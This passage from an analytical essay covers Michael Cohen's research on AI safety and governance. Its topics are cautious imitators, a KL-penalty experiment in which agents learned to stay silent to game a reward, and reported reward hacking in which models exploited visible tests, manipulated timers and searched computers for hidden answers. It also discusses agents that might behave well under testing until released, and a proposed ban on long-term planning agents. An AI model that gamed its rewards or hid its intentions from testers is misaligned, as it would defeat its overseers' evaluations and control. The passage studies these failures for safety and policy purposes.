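The model has to stay in the set for this to work. Until E happens, it makes the same predictions as the true model, so the ratio of its weight to the true model's stays at its initial value, c_E. The true model's weight can fall through bad luck, but the chance that it ever falls to a hundredth of its initial value, w(μ), is at most 1%. From this, Cohen and Hutter derive that the agent never causes E for the first time with probability at least

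1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)).

If c_E is 0.01 and w(μ) is 0.1, the zero-reward model starts with a weight of 0.001. The formula then gives −49 at β = 0.95, which guarantees nothing, and 0.99 at β = 0.99999.

Realistic values could be far less favourable. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor act for a while first can make the weight on the truth quite large. But that does not help with c_E, because no observation before E can distinguish the two models. If adding the catastrophe to the true model takes 100 extra bits, a prior that halves with each bit makes c_E about 10⁻³⁰, and β would need about 30 nines after the decimal point. The theorems do not establish how long an agent that cautious would depend on its mentor. They also require that a program can detect E within the computing limits on the agent's world-models.

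The paper shows a subtler gap with another example, in which a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. Whatever β is, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, so it outperforms its mentor, which an imitator would not do. But an observer will eventually become 99% sure that the choices do not come from a fair coin. If the mentor had made all the choices, the observer would probably never have become that sure.

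This is consistent with the safety theorem, which allows the mentor to cause E. With β close enough to 1, the mentor almost certainly makes the final choice that convinces the observer, after the agent has built up nearly all the evidence. Similarly, a mentor who would never cause a catastrophe alone might complete one that the agent had nearly brought about. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee assumes that the mentor can be trusted even in that situation.

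### Imitation

An imitation learner has no reward to take control of, so the argument about reward does not apply to it. The danger is that it will imitate badly, since one mistake can lead to situations the demonstrator would never have been in. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) addressed this in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator keeps a set of credible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

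Suppose two models are credible. One gives action A a probability of 0.9 and action B 0.1, and the other gives each 0.5. The imitator plays A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.1, and asks the demonstrator with probability 0.4. If the first model is right, the total probability of B is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.14, compared with 0.1 if the demonstrator had acted alone. In general, if the true model is one of the credible models and the imitator asks with probability q, no action is more than 1 + q times as likely as it would be if the demonstrator acted alone.

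These small excesses can build up over many steps, but Cohen and colleagues proved that an event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout has a limited probability with the imitator in charge. They also proved that the requests for help quickly become rare. The first result covers events that the demonstrator might cause with some small probability, whereas the pessimistic agent's theorem does not stop such events from becoming certain, as the coin example shows. The proof again assumes that the true demonstrator is among the models and that the models' weights are calculated exactly.

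In *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue informally that advanced imitators in general are unlikely to cause human extinction. They reason that people acting as they normally do would be very unlikely to cause it, so a system that accurately imitates them would be too. They reply to six objections, most of which suppose that some subroutine inside the imitator develops its own aims and takes control of the imitator's behaviour. They find each of these scenarios implausible.

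Wei Dai's aliens are a subroutine of this kind, and the cautious imitator has a defence against them. A treacherous model might give a dangerous action a probability of 0.99, but if an accurate model gives it one in a million, the imitator takes the action with at most a one-in-a-million probability and otherwise mostly asks for help. A neural network trained to imitate does not automatically have this protection, because it does not keep an explicit set of rival models. Imitation also limits an agent's ability, and in the 2019 forum debate Cohen dismissed plain imitation learning as uncompetitive.

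### Bayesian oracles and Scientist AI

Cohen has since applied similar caution to systems that only make predictions, in work led by Yoshua Bengio. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a guardrail that checks another AI's actions. It looks for a plausible but pessimistic hypothesis about an action, uses it to bound the probability of harm, and blocks the action if the bound is too high. The bounds depend on Bayesian weights that nobody can calculate exactly for a rich set of hypotheses, so a practical guardrail would need evidence that a trained network approximates them well. The Scientist AI proposal of 2025, also led by Bengio, describes a system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals, and that could serve as such a guardrail. The paper on a disinterested predictor continued this programme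 in 2026.

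## Experiments on language models and the proposal to ban untestable agents

AI companies train a language model to predict human text, which gives them a base model, and then usually apply reinforcement learning to make it more useful. To keep the reinforcement learning from producing strange behaviour, they commonly penalize the model for departing from the base model. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell present a theorem and an experiment suggesting that this penalty would not restrain an advanced agent.

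### A penalty the agent can afford

The safeguard is called KL regularization, because the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's behaviour from the base model's. If an agent always takes an action that the base model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000, its penalty is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9 units, called nats. The penalty is infinite for an action that the base model gives zero probability. If the base model were a perfect copy of a trusted person, an agent whose penalty was capped could therefore never do anything that the person would never do.

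But the base model only predicts the person, and a careful predictor rarely gives any action a probability of zero. Suppose the person never does X, but the base model gives X a probability of 1%. An agent that behaves exactly like the base model receives no penalty, yet it does X 1% of the time.

The theorem concerns an ideal base model, which assigns a weight to every computable model of human behaviour and, like AIXI, gives shorter programs more weight. Any of these models can be altered by adding an instruction to maximize reward once some event E has happened. As in the proof about the pessimistic agent, no data from before E can change the altered model's weight relative to the original's, but here that works against safety.

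If the instruction takes 20 bits, the altered models together hold at least about a millionth of the total weight. When E happens, the base model must assign at least that probability to the person now starting to maximize reward. The agent can then behave this way with certainty, and its total penalty for everything it does afterwards is at most 20 bits, or 14 nats. A real instruction would be longer, since it has to describe the event, the reward, a planning procedure and a target for how much reward to get. Cohen and colleagues expect the reward and the planning procedure to be short, but they find the length of the target harder to judge. Even 1,000 bits, spread over a million actions, would come to only a thousandth of a bit per action.

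More training data hardly helps. It covers some simple events that would otherwise have been unprecedented, but others keep occurring, and the agent can imitate people until one does. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

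### The silent teacher

The experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the Mixtral base model wrote the student's. After each student reply, a separate program scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The base model for the penalty was also Mixtral.

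Developers usually set a fixed penalty rate. Cohen and colleagues tried this, but either the penalty stopped affecting the agent once it had found a high-reward strategy, or the agent never learned anything. They instead gave each agent a total allowance of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. They trained three agents with the 20-nat allowance and four with the 10-nat allowance, and discarded one of the four because it had learned poorly.

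The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and a conversation has room for many empty replies. The agents used much of their allowance on the first few silences. Further silence used almost none of it, because the base model by then assigned silence a high probability. The agents also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. The agents with 10 nats moved towards silence, but their allowance was too small to keep it up.

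Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversations without raising the allowance. The average penalty per token fell, but the teachers did not become more like the base model. They produced empty lines about as often as before with an allowance of 10 nats, and more often with 20. Developers should therefore watch the total penalty rather than the average. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged the base model the better teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89% with the 20-nat agents.

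An allowance of 10 nats is enough for the agent to always do something that the base model would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. Nobody counted such conversations, but the guess is reasonable. If it is right, the agent is further from human behaviour than from the base model.

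The experiment did not test the argument's claim that reward-maximizing behaviour is simple, because the simplicity of silence does not come from maximizing reward. Cohen and colleagues also say that the base model and the training were too weak to produce the failure they predict. They used only one base model and one task, and the agents became bad teachers but not dangerous ones. Still, the agents found a simple behaviour that the base model had failed to rule out, and they made it routine.

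### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the penalty against a different base model, the cautious imitator that Cohen had designed with Hutter and Nanda. That imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any credible model of the person gives it, so it never overestimates how likely the person is to do something, provided that the true model is among the credible ones. An agent that stays within 10 nats of the imitator then also stays within 10 nats of the person. In the example of X, the penalty for doing X is infinite if even one credible model gives X zero probability.

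The drawback is that the credible models may disagree so much that the restriction rules out every action, and the agent must then stop and ask for help. There is also no known practical way to build such an imitator. A group of separately trained networks might approximate one, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility. They also expect the restriction to limit what the agent can achieve, and aim only for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

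### From ideal agents to trained networks

A sceptic can accept the theorem and deny that much about neural networks follows from it. The theorem shows that a reward-maximizing policy exists within the allowance, but not that training would find it. A network does not keep a list of programs with weights attached. Training strengthens behaviour that the network has tried and been rewarded for, and it cannot have rewarded the network for what it does after an event that has never happened. This extends Turner's objection to the argument about reward.

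Cohen and colleagues answer by citing OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's argument that networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs. They add that their ideal base model is a very careful and open-minded reasoner. If such a reasoner fails, developers should worry as their systems become more careful and open-minded. This is a good reason to look for the failure, but only experiments can show how closely a trained network follows the theory.

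Some relevant evidence comes from reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task its developers intended. According to *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR reported it in 2025 in OpenAI's o3 and, in a preliminary evaluation, in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's cases included exploiting visible tests, using cached answers and manipulating the evaluation's timer, according to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). Other work from 2025, including a study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, suggests that learning to exploit loopholes can lead to wider misbehaviour, such as deception.

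Reinforcement learning seems to make reward hacking more common. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a test in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* treats this result as strong evidence that reinforcement learning raises the rate. *EvalSafetyGap* calls it only suggestive, which seems fairer because the evidence comes from a single family of models.

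In the newest study, *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent coding models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects. Each task was to fix or extend code that the project's own programmers had since changed. Gui removed the later versions of the code and blocked the network, so the models had no answer to find. Nearly all the models looked for one anyway, mostly on the hardest tasks. They typically began with honest work. When they got stuck, they searched the project's history, then its underlying storage, and then the rest of the computer.

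Gui calls this a "learned shortcut" that models pick up from training tasks in which the answer leaks. *Maco-RL* (2026) supports this explanation. Its developers saw models copy leaked solutions during training and removed the leaks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants loopholes in 89 coding tasks to detect such behaviour automatically. It also notes reports of models exploiting previously unknown weaknesses in their evaluations.

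All these models exploited, or tried to exploit, a flawed test. Cohen predicts something more ambitious, a long-term plan to seize control of reward and keep it. A model that copies an answer benefits within the current task, so it doesn't need goals that extend beyond it. Even in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), where researchers let a model alter the program that scored it, the model did not have to defend its control against anyone. The researchers also stress that this access is not typical of production systems.

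The studies support one step in Cohen's argument, that a model can pursue the score instead of what the score is meant to measure. They don't show that models plan to secure reward over the long term. Gui's explanation fits Turner's account at least as well as it fits Cohen's, since a model can repeat a rewarded habit without representing where reward comes from. A model that gave up reward on its current task to gain control over later rewards would be better evidence for Cohen's argument.

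### The proposal in Science

Cohen does not think governments should wait for such evidence. He and Osborne gave *Oral evidence* (2023) on AI governance to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, where Cohen said that superhuman AI could kill everyone. He compared today's training to teaching a dog with treats, and warned that a bear would take the treats by force. He wanted to regulate only agents that plan over the long term using a learned model of the world, not AI in general. He thought there was a small chance of such a danger within five years, and some chance that it was 60 years away.

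Cohen developed the proposal in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in Science in April 2024 with Bengio, Russell and the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield. The paper is about what they call long-term planning agents (LTPAs), which are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal better over a long period. The main example is reinforcement learning agents with long horizons.

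Regulators usually ask developers to test a dangerous product, but a test might not work on a capable LTPA. To find out whether an agent would take control if it could, testers have to give it a chance. The agent may succeed if the chance is real, and if it recognizes that the chance is fake, it has a reason to behave well until its developers release it. In a 2024 Center for AI Policy podcast interview, *Michael K. Cohen on Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, Cohen said that years of successful tests on agents that could be fooled would be irrelevant to agents that couldn't.

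The dilemma depends on how well an agent can recognize a test. Some models in Gui's study realized they were in a benchmark and kept trying to find the answers, so recognizing a test does not always make today's models behave well. A model that was trying to secure its release would have hidden this behaviour.

Cohen and colleagues propose that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable LTPAs and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting to help governments prevent unlawful development. In the interview, Cohen said that regulators should relax the ban once researchers can show that such agents would be safe.

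Since regulators cannot safely test for the dangerous capabilities, they would estimate the resources needed to produce them. An LTPA would count as dangerously capable if its developers had used "enough resources to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities". Cohen suggested that experts list the abilities an agent would need to escape human control, then estimate the computing power and kind of training that could produce them. He called computing power a crude measure and did not settle on a limit. His examples ranged from 10 to the power of "20 something" operations to 10 to the power of "30 something".

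In 2024, Cohen did not regard existing language models as dangerous in this way. He told the Center for AI Policy that they were technically reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones", and that their strength came from imitating human text. But by late 2026, according to Gui, developers of coding agents relied mostly on tasks with automatically checkable rewards, so imitation probably explains less of what the newest models can do.

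### Objections to a ban

The change in training methods makes it harder to say what an LTPA is. A coding agent imitates human text, learns from reward and plans through many steps, but each of its training tasks may be short. Whether the definition covers it depends on what counts as "designed" and as a "long" period. Cohen told the Commons committee that a regulator could judge an algorithm by its design without understanding the network it produces. This approach works well for pure imitators, which he would exempt, and for agents built only to maximize long-term reward, but most current systems lie between the two.

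Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research objects to using computing power as the measure. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), he points out that modern agents get much of their planning ability from computation they do while working, which a limit on training does not cover. He would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without a person's involvement. For example, an agent might be allowed ten actions once there was enough evidence that any sequence of nine was very safe. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), Boddy and Joseph likewise propose measuring and controlling an agent's agency directly, which they treat as separate from its intelligence.

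A limit on autonomy would cover agents that need little training, but the testing dilemma still applies. The evidence that nine actions are safe comes from watching agents take nine actions, and a capable agent could behave well until it was allowed enough actions to succeed. Osogami himself notes that an agent might act harmlessly until a chosen date. He also finds the case against ever building LTPAs compelling, and offers his limit as part of a wider system of rules. The two proposals could be combined by banning the most capable agents and limiting the autonomy of the rest.

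A ban would also sacrifice some benefits. Cohen accepts that it would stop some harmless agents, and that an agent can meet the definition of an LTPA without being dangerous. He argues that researchers can narrow the ban as they learn to tell safe agents from unsafe ones, but that governments shouldn't wait for this before acting. He also told the committee that imitators could bring enormous economic benefits at much less risk. However, in *The loss of control of AI*, a 2026 talk at the University of Maryland, he said that pessimism, imitation and myopia all seem to unavoidably make a system less capable. He concluded that countries will have to coordinate to avoid a race to the bottom.

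That makes enforcement across borders the hardest problem for the proposal. Cohen asked the committee to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would in fact kill everyone who might benefit from it. If every government understood this, none would race to press it. But the example assumes that governments agree about the danger, which they don't yet. Cohen describes academics as very divided about it, and a government that doubted it would still see a reason to race. For countries that won't sign a treaty, he suggests restricting access to the necessary hardware.

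In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) makes a similar case for limits on superintelligence. He admits that controlling software worldwide seems almost impossible, but argues that governments can much more easily control the huge amounts of computing power behind it. China and the United States, at least, would first have to decide, each for its own reasons, not to build superintelligence. Controls on computing power would weaken if developers learned to build dangerous agents with much less of it.

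### The proposal and current law

The American state laws of late 2026 are much less restrictive. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027) and Illinois's SB 315 rely on published safety frameworks, incident reports or independent audits. None bans LTPAs or any similar class of agent. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would not have banned them either. Cohen defended that bill in 2024 but said it was not really about losing control of AI.

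The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but it does not ban long-term planning agents. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Cohen and colleagues would use a similar measure, but exceeding the Act's threshold brings duties such as technical documentation rather than a prohibition.

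The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that uncertainty about the scope of this duty may lead to underreporting, and says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Cohen thinks more openness about companies' safety tests could help in the meantime. But incident reports come only after something has gone wrong, and auditing a safety test doesn't make it reliable if the agent can recognize that it is being tested.
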